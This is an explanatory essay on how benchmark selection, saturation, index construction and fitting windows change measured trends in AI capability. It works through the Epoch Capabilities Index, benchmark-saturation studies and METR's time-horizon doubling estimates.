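# How the choice of benchmarks, dates and models changes measured trends in AI progress

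## How a progress trend is built from benchmarks, and where choices enter

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 graduate-level science questions, so a model that answers 149 of them correctly scores 75%. To get a trend, researchers plot the scores of many models against the models' release dates and draw a line through the points. The slope of the line, in percentage points per year, is the measured pace of progress.

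Forecasters extend such lines to estimate when models will be able to do a given kind of work. Some AI companies' safety policies call for stronger safeguards once AI speeds up AI research by a set amount, and one sign of such a speed-up would be a trend that turns upward. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports on the abilities that bear most on automating AI research. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, hopes that capability scores could serve as an early warning of sudden acceleration. These uses all assume that a bend in the chart comes from the models, but it can also come from how the chart was made.

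### Scores and composite indexes

Many problems with trend lines arise because percentage scores have a floor and a ceiling. A weak model and a far weaker one both score 0% on a hard benchmark, while a strong model and a much stronger one both score close to 100%. (On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing raises the floor to about 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can hold the ceiling below 100%.) Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the leading models score so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). A chart of one benchmark therefore covers a short period. To track progress over longer periods, researchers combine several benchmarks into a composite index, which gives each model a single number.

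The simplest composite is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a prominent one, which combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the company chooses the weights. The average also inherits the floors and ceilings of its benchmarks, so some have to be replaced from time to time, which makes scores harder to compare over long periods. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, needed a consistent measure of model quality across more than two years. They did not use the Artificial Analysis index because the company rescales it whenever it revises the benchmarks. Instead, they estimated their own scale from the underlying scores.

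The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is also an estimated scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it includes 41 benchmarks. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is from the pattern of scores, and doing well on harder benchmarks counts for more, so nobody assigns the weights by hand.

### The formula behind the Epoch index

The core of the index is one equation, which Epoch AI took from item response theory, a method that education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams:

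score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A model far above the difficulty scores near 100%, and a model far below it scores near 0%. In between, the score climbs almost in a straight line.

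The third quantity, α, is the benchmark slope. It fixes how steep the S is, and so how much capability a model must gain to get from a poor score to a good one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a benchmark slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. To get from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on the first and about 13 on the second. (The slope of a trend line is something else again: capability gained per year.)

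C, D and α are all unknown at the start. The fit finds them together by searching for the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. In the original study, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each, which reduces the effect of the gaps. Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because they had too little overlap.

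The fit uses no release dates, so any straight-line rise in capability over time is a finding rather than an assumption. Its units are arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every benchmark slope would predict exactly the same scores. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025. On that scale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI had just replaced its least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which attaches a range of plausible values to each model. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

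### One steady climb on three benchmarks

Suppose one new model comes out each year for four years, and capability rises by one unit each time, from 0 to 3. Three benchmarks all have α = 1.5 but differ in difficulty. The second year's model has capability C = 1 and the middle benchmark has difficulty D = 1.5, so the model's score is σ(α(C − D)) = σ(1.5 × (−0.5)) = σ(−0.75) ≈ 0.32, or 32%. The other scores are calculated the same way.

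| Year | Capability C | Easy (D = −1) | Middle (D = 1.5) | Hard (D = 4) | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 82% | 10% | 0.2% | 31% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 32% | 1% | 43% |
| 3 | 2 | 99% | 68% | 5% | 57% |
| 4 | 3 | 99.8% | 90% | 18% | 69% |

Each column shows the same models improving at a constant rate, but the trend depends on the benchmark. On the easy benchmark, progress appears to stall, with gains of 13 points, then 4, then less than 1. On the middle benchmark, scores rise in a nearly straight line. On the hard benchmark, growth is close to exponential, with scores roughly quadrupling every year, and someone who saw only that chart could conclude that AI progress had just sharply accelerated.

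Averaging helps here only because the three benchmarks' difficulties happen to be spread evenly around the models' abilities. The three-way average gains 12, 14 and 12 points, close to a straight line. If the easy benchmark is dropped, the average of the other two gains about 12 points in the first interval, then 20 and 18, which looks like an acceleration. If the hard one is dropped instead, the gains are 18, 20 and 12, which looks like a slowdown. An analyst might reasonably drop the easy benchmark because it has saturated, or the hard one because no early model could do any of it.

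Solving the formula for C undoes this, provided that D and α are right. The result is C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α, where s is the score as a fraction. The fourth-year score in each of the three columns gives C = 3.

Real scores are noisy, however, and noise distorts inferred capability most when scores are near the floor or ceiling. Lowering the fourth-year score on the easy benchmark by half a percentage point reduces the inferred capability from 3 to about 2.3, a loss of most of a year's progress. The same reduction on the middle benchmark lowers it only to 2.96. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* gives rough estimates of this effect for the ECI. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, would place a model's index value within about 0.75 points either way, while a score of 95% would leave an uncertainty of about 4 points.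 The post cautions that its noise model is crude at the extremes, so the second figure is less reliable than the first.

The pattern in the toy example also appears in real data. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) arranged benchmarks from easy to hard in four domains. The mathematics benchmarks range from a 150-question sample of the broad test MMLU-Pro, through three years of the AIME school competition, to the small and much harder APEX sets. Later models came close to saturating the easier benchmarks, while estimated capability kept rising with release date in all four domains.

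*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds its own index to track AI prices, found that uncertainty was largest for the weakest fifth of models. It more than halved towards the top of the scale, because companies and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks. The paper had expected the opposite, since the newest models are the ones that score close to the maximum on benchmarks. The older models are therefore the poorly measured ones, and they supply the baseline for judging whether progress has sped up.

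### What a fitted index still depends on

Solving for difficulty does not correct for which skills the benchmarks test. C summarizes performance on the benchmarks in the fit, so if most of them are mathematical, a company that concentrates on mathematics will appear to pull ahead in general capability. Ho and colleagues think their set was probably tilted towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into halves and entering them separately can also change the result, because that material then counts roughly twice, even though the models' answers are the same.

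Epoch AI aims for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It also needs scores that run from 0 to 1, which rules out leaderboards that rank models by head-to-head contests. The resulting pool has gaps. It contains almost no cybersecurity tests, for instance, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to produce a cyber version of the index.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering to show how much the choice of benchmarks changes a model's score. A model that scores 160 on the mathematics version and 155 on the general one is better at mathematics than its overall score would suggest. These versions can't be used to compare the pace of progress in different fields, because Epoch AI scales each one so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Every version therefore shows a 20-point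 gain between those two models, however much progress the field made.

Whether one number can represent capability at all is an open question. Ho and colleagues assumed that it can, for simplicity, and found exceptions. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse on one that involves recognising places from images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* responds to such findings by rebuilding the index with four skill axes. *The Price of Intelligence* had too little data to settle whether one number is enough. Its scale had a correlation of 0.93 with the ECI across 504 models, but the paper notes that almost any competent measure of capability would pass such a check. A high correlation is also weak evidence of agreement about pace, because two indexes can rank models in nearly the same order and still differ on when progress accelerated.

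### Benchmarks, model set and time window

An analyst makes three choices that can change a trend: which benchmarks to use, which models to fit the line to (the model set), and which dates the data starts and ends on (the time window).

Many charts include only frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model when they came out. This keeps small, cheap models from distorting the trend, but because different companies lead at different times, the frontier can speed up even when no company does. Suppose one company's models score 0, 1, 2, 3 over four years and another's score −2, 0, 2, 4. Each company improves at a steady rate, but the frontier goes 0, 1, 2, 4, and its yearly gain doubles at the end because the faster company has taken the lead. An analyst can avoid this by fitting each company separately, but each fit then has far fewer points. Something related may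 have happened in the actual index. In a November 2026 comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that the frontier's speed-up in 2024 was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's came about a year later.

Analysts usually test for a speed-up by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, the date at which the trend may change slope. Some fix this date beforehand, and others estimate it from the data, as Ho and colleagues did. The slope ratio is the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it, and a value above 1 means acceleration. In the three-benchmark example, the average without the easy benchmark gives a slope ratio of about 1.6 with a breakpoint in the second year, even though the models' true ratio is 1.

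This measure is a ratio of slopes, so it does not depend on an index's arbitrary units, but it does assume that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in capability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure meets that condition the way degrees Celsius do for heat, and compares the ECI to IQ in this respect. The objection has some force, because stretching the scale unevenly can create or remove an acceleration, and the benchmark data give limited guidance about the right shape. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted the scores about equally well.

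The choice of time window also changes the measured trend. In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues used data from 2023 onwards, because earlier results are sparse, and found the frontier rising by 0.55 units a year on the study's original scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Including earlier models lowered the estimate to 0.42. The end date also affects forecasts. One made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low, because the next models to advance the frontier were all reasoning models, which are trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, largely through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts).

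Carrying the 0.42 and 0.55 trends forward three years from late 2025 gives forecasts of about 3.8 and 4.5 units, respectively. Ho and colleagues also estimated how their scale converts into METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. By that conversion, the 0.7-unit difference between the forecasts is about a thirteenfold difference in task length. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the conversion because data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing far shorter tasks in real research work than such extrapolations imply.

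## Do AI benchmarks saturate ever faster?

People also measure progress by how quickly benchmarks saturate. If each new benchmark saturates sooner than the one before, AI progress would seem to be accelerating. Much of the evidence for this goes back to one chart in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). The paper reported that models used to take decades to pass estimates of human performance on a benchmark, but routinely did so within a few years on newer datasets.

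### The charts and their benchmarks

The 2021 chart has a line for each of six benchmarks: MNIST (handwritten digits), Switchboard (telephone speech), ImageNet (photographs), two versions of the reading test SQuAD, and GLUE (a collection of language tasks). Every line starts at −1, the first result on that benchmark, and reaches 0 when a model matches human performance. Kiela and colleagues used the chart to argue that the field needed better benchmarks, because models that had passed human level still failed on simple examples designed to challenge them. Scientists and publications were instead using it to demonstrate accelerating progress, according to Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 update by Kiela and three co-authors.

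The update added newer tests for language models. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* plots twelve benchmarks from it, with data up to 2023: the original six plus SuperGLUE (a harder successor to GLUE), HellaSwag (predicting how a scene continues), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems). The oldest benchmarks cover images and speech, while the newer ones nearly all test language models, so comparing old benchmarks with new ones also compares different kinds of task.

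The chart omits several tests from the same years. One is Adversarial NLI, from 2019, which measures whether models can tell if one statement follows from another, using examples that annotators wrote to fool the best models of the time. Kiela and colleagues report in the same paper that models scoring above 90% on two older tests of this skill could not get past 50% on Adversarial NLI's later rounds. The chart also omits ARC-AGI, from 2019, and MATH, a set of competition problems that came out seven months before GSM8K and is much harder. Someone who in 2023 saw these three tests instead of SuperGLUE, HellaSwag and GSM8K might well have concluded that benchmarks were lasting longer.

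According to Voronoi's *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks*, the 2025 edition of Stanford's annual AI Index compared AI with human performance in eight areas: image classification, visual reasoning, reading comprehension, English language understanding, multitask language understanding, competition mathematics, PhD-level science questions and multimodal understanding. The list does not include programming, speech or long tasks for AI agents. For an earlier edition, the team analysed about 50 benchmarks and published just over 20, leaving some out because they showed so little progress in 2022, according to an interview in Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*. (On ImageNet, the best score rose by 0.1 percentage points that year.) Progress on a benchmark can stall because models have reached the ceiling or because it is still too hard for them. Leaving out the benchmarks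 that are still too hard makes benchmarks look less durable than they are.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) avoids some of this hand-picking by using a much larger sample of 1,688 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. A large fraction quickly approached saturation. Others improved continuously, and some stagnated and then improved in a burst. This is good evidence that many benchmarks saturate quickly, but it does not establish that they are saturating faster than they used to.

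### How steady progress can look like acceleration

The chart's scale is one source of distortion. Contextual AI's formula places a score X at (X − human) / |start − human|, where "human" is the human score and "start" is the best baseline in the paper that introduced the benchmark. If people score 90% on two benchmarks with baselines of 85% and 30%, models must gain 5 points on the first and 60 on the second to match them, but both lines rise from −1 to 0.

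The starting score also affects how long a benchmark lasts. On the S-shaped curve from the three-benchmark example above, with a benchmark slope of 1.5 and capability rising by one unit a year, models take about one year to reach 95% if the best model scores 80% when the benchmark comes out. They take two years if it scores 50%, and nearly four if it scores 5%. Benchmark lifetimes could therefore shrink by three quarters with no change in the pace of AI progress, just because researchers had started to release easier tests.

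After GLUE and SuperGLUE, however, researchers made much harder benchmarks. On Contextual AI's chart, the lines for the newer benchmarks are slightly less steep, which indicates a small slowdown. Contextual AI attributes this to the harder benchmarks and to a change in testing, since evaluators had begun to give models only a few worked examples, or none. It still found a large difference from the period before the recent AI boom.

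Whether a model has reached human level depends on which people it is compared with. If crowdworkers score 35% on an exam and specialists score 90%, a model that scores 44% on the day of release is above the first group and far below the second. The result also depends on how the questions were chosen. Kiela and colleagues note that models had passed human performance on the first version of SQuAD. Models remained far behind people on a dataset with the same format and the same kind of Wikipedia passages, but with questions that crowdworkers had written to fool a model. Benchmarks with no measured human performance cannot appear on this kind of chart.

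The most serious problem, though, is the date on which the data end. Suppose researchers release three benchmarks at the start of every second year, and these always take the same time to saturate: one year for the easy one, three for the medium one and five for the hard one. At the end of 2023, someone charts every benchmark that has saturated so far.

| Released | Years of data | Lifetimes on the chart | Missing from the chart | Average on the chart |
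|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 | 1, 3 and 5 years | None | 3 years |
| 2020 | 4 | 1 and 3 years | Hard | 2 years |
| 2022 | 2 | 1 year | Medium and hard | 1 year |

The average lifetime appears to fall from three years to one, even though the example assumes it stays constant. Of the benchmarks from 2022, only the easy one has had time to saturate, so the average for that year includes no others.

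### Keeping unsaturated benchmarks in the data

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They don't know how long those patients will live, but leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Survival analysis includes these patients by recording that each lived at least until the trial ended. Statisticians call such observations censored, and a benchmark that hasn't saturated is censored in the same way.

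The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, goes through the ages at which benchmarks saturate. At each age it takes the benchmarks that are still unsaturated and under observation, and works out what share of them survive. It then multiplies these shares together. For the nine benchmarks in the table:

- At age one, three of the nine saturate, so 2/3 survive. The two unsaturated benchmarks from 2022 drop out of observation at age two.
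- At age three, four are left and two of them saturate. Half survive this step, which makes 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 overall. The hard benchmark from 2020 drops out at age four.
- At age five, the one remaining benchmark saturates, and the surviving share falls to zero.

By this estimate, a third of benchmarks last one year, a third last three years and a third last five, which exactly matches the lifetimes set in the example. The median lifetime is three years, whereas using only the six saturated benchmarks would have given a median of two years.

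Comparing benchmarks from different release years at the same age shows whether their lifetimes are shrinking. Here, one in three benchmarks from each release year had saturated by age two, so there is no trend.

Survival analysis assumes that benchmarks drop out of the data for reasons unrelated to how long they would have lasted. This holds when data collection ends, but not when a company stops running a benchmark because its models do badly on it. The method also cannot account for benchmarks that nobody recorded, or correct for differences in starting scores and human baselines.

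*The Price of Intelligence* contains a real case of censoring, because 61 of its 64 benchmarks had not yet saturated when its data ended in August 2026. It counts a benchmark as saturated once at least half of the top tenth of models score within five points of 100%. HellaSwag, released in 2019, and the hardest level of MATH, released in 2021, each took about four years to saturate. A set of mock questions for the AIME mathematics competition, released in December 2024, saturated in 2026, after less than two years.

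On a chart, those three would look like a sudden acceleration, but only one of the 25 benchmarks released in 2024 or later had saturated when the data ended. For now, one quick saturation is weak evidence of a trend, though many of the other 24 had been out for less than two years and may still turn out to be short-lived.

### What counts as saturated

The number of benchmarks that *The Price of Intelligence* counts as saturated depends on how close to perfect the scores must be. It counts one benchmark, the hardest level of MATH, when scores must be within two points of perfect, three when they must be within five, and six when they must be within ten. SuperGLUE is not among the three, although Contextual AI says it saturated in under a year. Contextual AI uses human performance as the threshold, while *The Price of Intelligence* requires a near-perfect score. The panel also has SuperGLUE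 scores for only eight models.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models, rather than using either finishing line. Its sample is 60 text-only benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old. Most were included because they appeared in at least five of the reports that AI companies published between January 2022 and November 2025. The rest came from highly cited papers or were added to fill gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual tests.

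Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the random error one would expect in that gap (SE):

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the error, and 0 as it grows. On MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap of 1 point. The estimated error is 3.4 points, so the ratio R is about 0.30 and the index is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.9 or more very high saturation, and one from 0.7 to 0.9 high.

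An error of 3.4 points is large for a test with 500 questions. The formula produces it by using the square root of the number of questions, about 22 here, so that a few enormous test sets don't dominate the results. If the formula used 500 instead, the error would be about 0.7 points and the index would be 0.14, which is in the study's low band.

By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, but that count depends on the index's settings. Only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band when the index used the full number of questions, 23% when it ignored the number of questions, and 48% when it compared the top three models rather than the top five. The ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated was much more stable, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The study is therefore stronger evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

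The index can also be high when models are far from the ceiling. LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, had an index of 0.99 even though the leading models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, which a new kind of model could end.

They also tested what predicts saturation, and age and size had the most consistent effects. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and those with more questions were less so. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, though only four benchmarks in the sample had private questions. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant after controlling for age.

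In the simple comparison, age had a modest effect that was not statistically significant. About 43% of benchmarks released in the past two years were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old. The small gap could be a sign of acceleration, since the newer benchmarks reached nearly the same saturation rate in far less time. It could also arise because companies tend to keep reporting tests that are still informative, so the old benchmarks in the sample may be unusually durable. The study cannot show whether benchmark lifetimes have changed because it has no saturation dates.

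### Hard benchmarks that fell quickly

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many disciplines, is one of the least saturated benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues discuss in detail. Its index was 0.22, with 11 points between the first and fifth models, but those models were from 2025 and scores have risen a great deal since. When Phan and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, which probably account for some of the gain. The exam's makers have also issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in tests by Artificial Analysis in October.

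Scores on other hard benchmarks have also risen fast. FrontierMath came out in November 2024, and models had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 essay *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, is further from saturation. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

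People cite these benchmarks partly because scores on them rose so quickly, so they are a selected group too. They are still stronger evidence than GLUE or SuperGLUE, because their rapid gains can't be explained by the benchmarks being easy at release. However, they don't fit the claim that each benchmark saturates sooner than the last, since GLUE saturated within a year of its release in 2018 and Humanity's Last Exam was still unsaturated after 22 months.

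A fairer test compares benchmarks in the same field that were all very hard for models at first. One such benchmark is MATH, where the best score in the original 2021 paper was 6.9%. Its hardest level took about four years to saturate. FrontierMath is much harder, but models came close to saturating it in less than two years. This suggests faster progress in mathematics, where AI companies have concentrated much of their effort, but it is only one pair of benchmarks.

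Kiela and colleagues' claim that benchmarks now last years rather than decades holds up well for tests of language models. The stronger claim that lifetimes keep getting shorter is plausible for hard mathematics but unproven in general. Settling it would take a survival analysis that includes benchmarks that are not yet saturated. The analysis would need to compare benchmarks from different release years at the same age, using only those that were equally hard for the models available when they were released.

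## METR's time-horizon chart and the growth rates fitted to it

METR's time horizon measures models in human working time, so it has no ceiling, unlike a percentage score. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR plots these horizons against release dates, starting with GPT-2 in 2019, and finds exponential growth. The yearly growth rate can more than double depending on which years the fit covers.

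### From task times to a doubling time

To set the length of each task, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it against the clock, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR released in January 2026, has 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of them lacked usable timings, so METR used an expert's value for their length instead.

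Next, each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The equation has the same form as the one behind the Epoch index, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans instead of estimating it from the models' scores, so its results are in hours rather than arbitrary units.

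If h is two hours and β is 0.7, the model should succeed on 81% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 62% at one-hour tasks, 38% at four-hour tasks and 27% at eight-hour tasks. These are averages, and success rates can vary a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

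METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which it reads off the same curve and which is only 17 minutes in the example. METR (2026) cautions that the two horizons are not independent estimates. With just two parameters, the curve cannot fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

The last step is to fit a straight line to log h against release date. A straight line on a log scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. As with the Epoch index, the estimates of h do not use release dates, so the exponential trend is an empirical finding.

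### Different windows, different doubling times

METR published the original chart in March 2025. The time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months when the trend was fitted from 2019, and about every four months when it was fitted from 2024. Later accounts quote one or the other as the chart's result. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives seven months, while *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives four.

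Time Horizon 1.1 also shows faster growth in recent years than over the full period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses METR's data to model AI-driven research, cites a doubling time of 196 days for 2019–2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). It uses the faster figure because people have applied frontier AI to research only in the later period.

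A horizon that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) per year. The last column of the table starts from a horizon of one hour, about that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

| Window and suite | Doubling time | Growth per year | One hour becomes, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019, original suite | About 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 hours |
| 2019–2025, Time Horizon 1.1 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 hours |
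| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 48 hours |
| From 2024, original suite | About 4 months | 8 times | 64 hours |

The two fits to the original suite differ by a factor of six after two years. Extrapolating 21 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to November 2026 gives a time horizon of about 8 hours with seven-month doubling and about 37 hours with four-month doubling. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that frontier models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The four-month fit, which used the shorter window, was much closer to this, although METR had added longer tasks to the suite by then and a work week is a rough figure.

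The long window did badly partly because it gives a lot of weight to a few old models. Of the 15 frontier models in the data that Ge and colleagues took from METR, only three (GPT-2, davinci-002 and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct) came out before GPT-4 in March 2023. Their horizons were so short that METR measured them largely on a separate set of 66 small tasks, most of which take a person under a minute. The first four years of the trend therefore depend on three models tested largely on a different kind of task from the later ones.

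Very short windows have the opposite weakness, because they are sensitive to an error in a single model's horizon. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. One such error can easily produce an apparent acceleration of this size. Suppose horizons actually double every six months, but the last model's horizon is overestimated by a factor of two. Over one year, comparing the first and last models would then show three doublings instead of two, or one every four months. Over six years, the same error would only shorten the doubling time from 6 months to about 5.5.

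### A sigmoid fitted to the same data

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the 15 frontier models, the last of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date and γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches. The fitted curve stops getting steeper and begins to level off at its inflection point, on 6 June 2025. Ge and colleagues presented this date as evidence against METR's statement that there was no sign of a slowdown. They claimed that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, not that a plateau was certain.

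Early data can't settle a dispute like this because a sigmoid starts out nearly exponential. If the two curves share the same early growth, the sigmoid falls short of the exponential by the fraction of its ceiling it has reached. It is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling, 10% lower at 10%, and 50% lower at the inflection point, which is halfway to the ceiling. METR's confidence intervals often extend from half to double the estimate, so a 10% shortfall is too small to detect. By the time the gap is large enough to see, the sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling. METR gives a related reason for not fitting a sigmoid, which is that small differences in the early data lead to wildly different ceilings.

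Ge and colleagues also minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR's line minimises squared errors in its logarithm. When errors are measured in the horizon itself, a 10% miss on a two-hour horizon counts for far more than a tenfold miss on a horizon of a few seconds, so the latest few models determine the shape of the curve. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR's line was not fitted to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. Their results show how unfair it can be. A more flexible exponential model, which they fitted in another way, had an error of 2,875, even though it can reproduce METR's simple exponential almost exactly.

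Later models have provided a better test, and the slowdown that Ge and colleagues predicted did not happen. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after their inflection date with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so if their curve passed near that value, its ceiling was at most about four and a half hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to the chart in December 2025 with a horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes, but the confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, so this result alone did not rule out the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached almost 12 hours in February 2026, and in May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its suite could reliably measure. These last two figures come from Time Horizon 1.1 rather than the suite Ge and colleagues used, but a change of tasks is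 unlikely to explain a more than threefold gap.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model that multiplies a sigmoid for the base model by the contribution of a second sigmoid for reasoning. It put the inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast stayed close to METR's original exponential until July 2026 and then flattened. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5 would give a time horizon of a little under 7 hours by July 2026, and the model allows roughly one more doubling after that, to about 13 or 14 hours, which Mythos Preview had already exceeded.

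The idea behind this model has held up better than its dates. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several sigmoids, each starting later than the last, grows roughly exponentially until the final one levels off. A long exponential trend may therefore be a series of separate breakthroughs, and it would end if they stopped coming. The horizons measured so far cannot rule this out. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four trend shapes to the Time Horizon 1.1 data with a single statistical model and found that they fit about equally well but gave sharply different forecasts.

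### How few tasks a horizon can depend on

In 2025 the time horizon of frontier models rose from about one hour to four, but the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from the end of that year, objected that people were drawing conclusions about investment and AI timelines from far too small a sample. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. There were only six tasks in that longer range, and most were cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have held back on training in cybersecurity because of its potential for misuse.

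Descriptions of the tasks were also public, and many of the tasks were in fields that AI companies were working hard on anyway, such as cybersecurity and machine-learning engineering. A company could raise its models' horizons by training on similar problems, whether or not it meant to. Better statistics cannot fix this, because the horizons would be correct for METR's tasks and still overstate progress on other work.

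The post's third objection was that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. Its author recovered the trend using only each model's overall accuracy, without knowing which tasks the model had solved. A reader made a similar point using the scores of OpenAI's o3 (66%), GPT-5 (70%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (75%). The nine-percentage-point rise from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to roughly a tripling of the time horizon.

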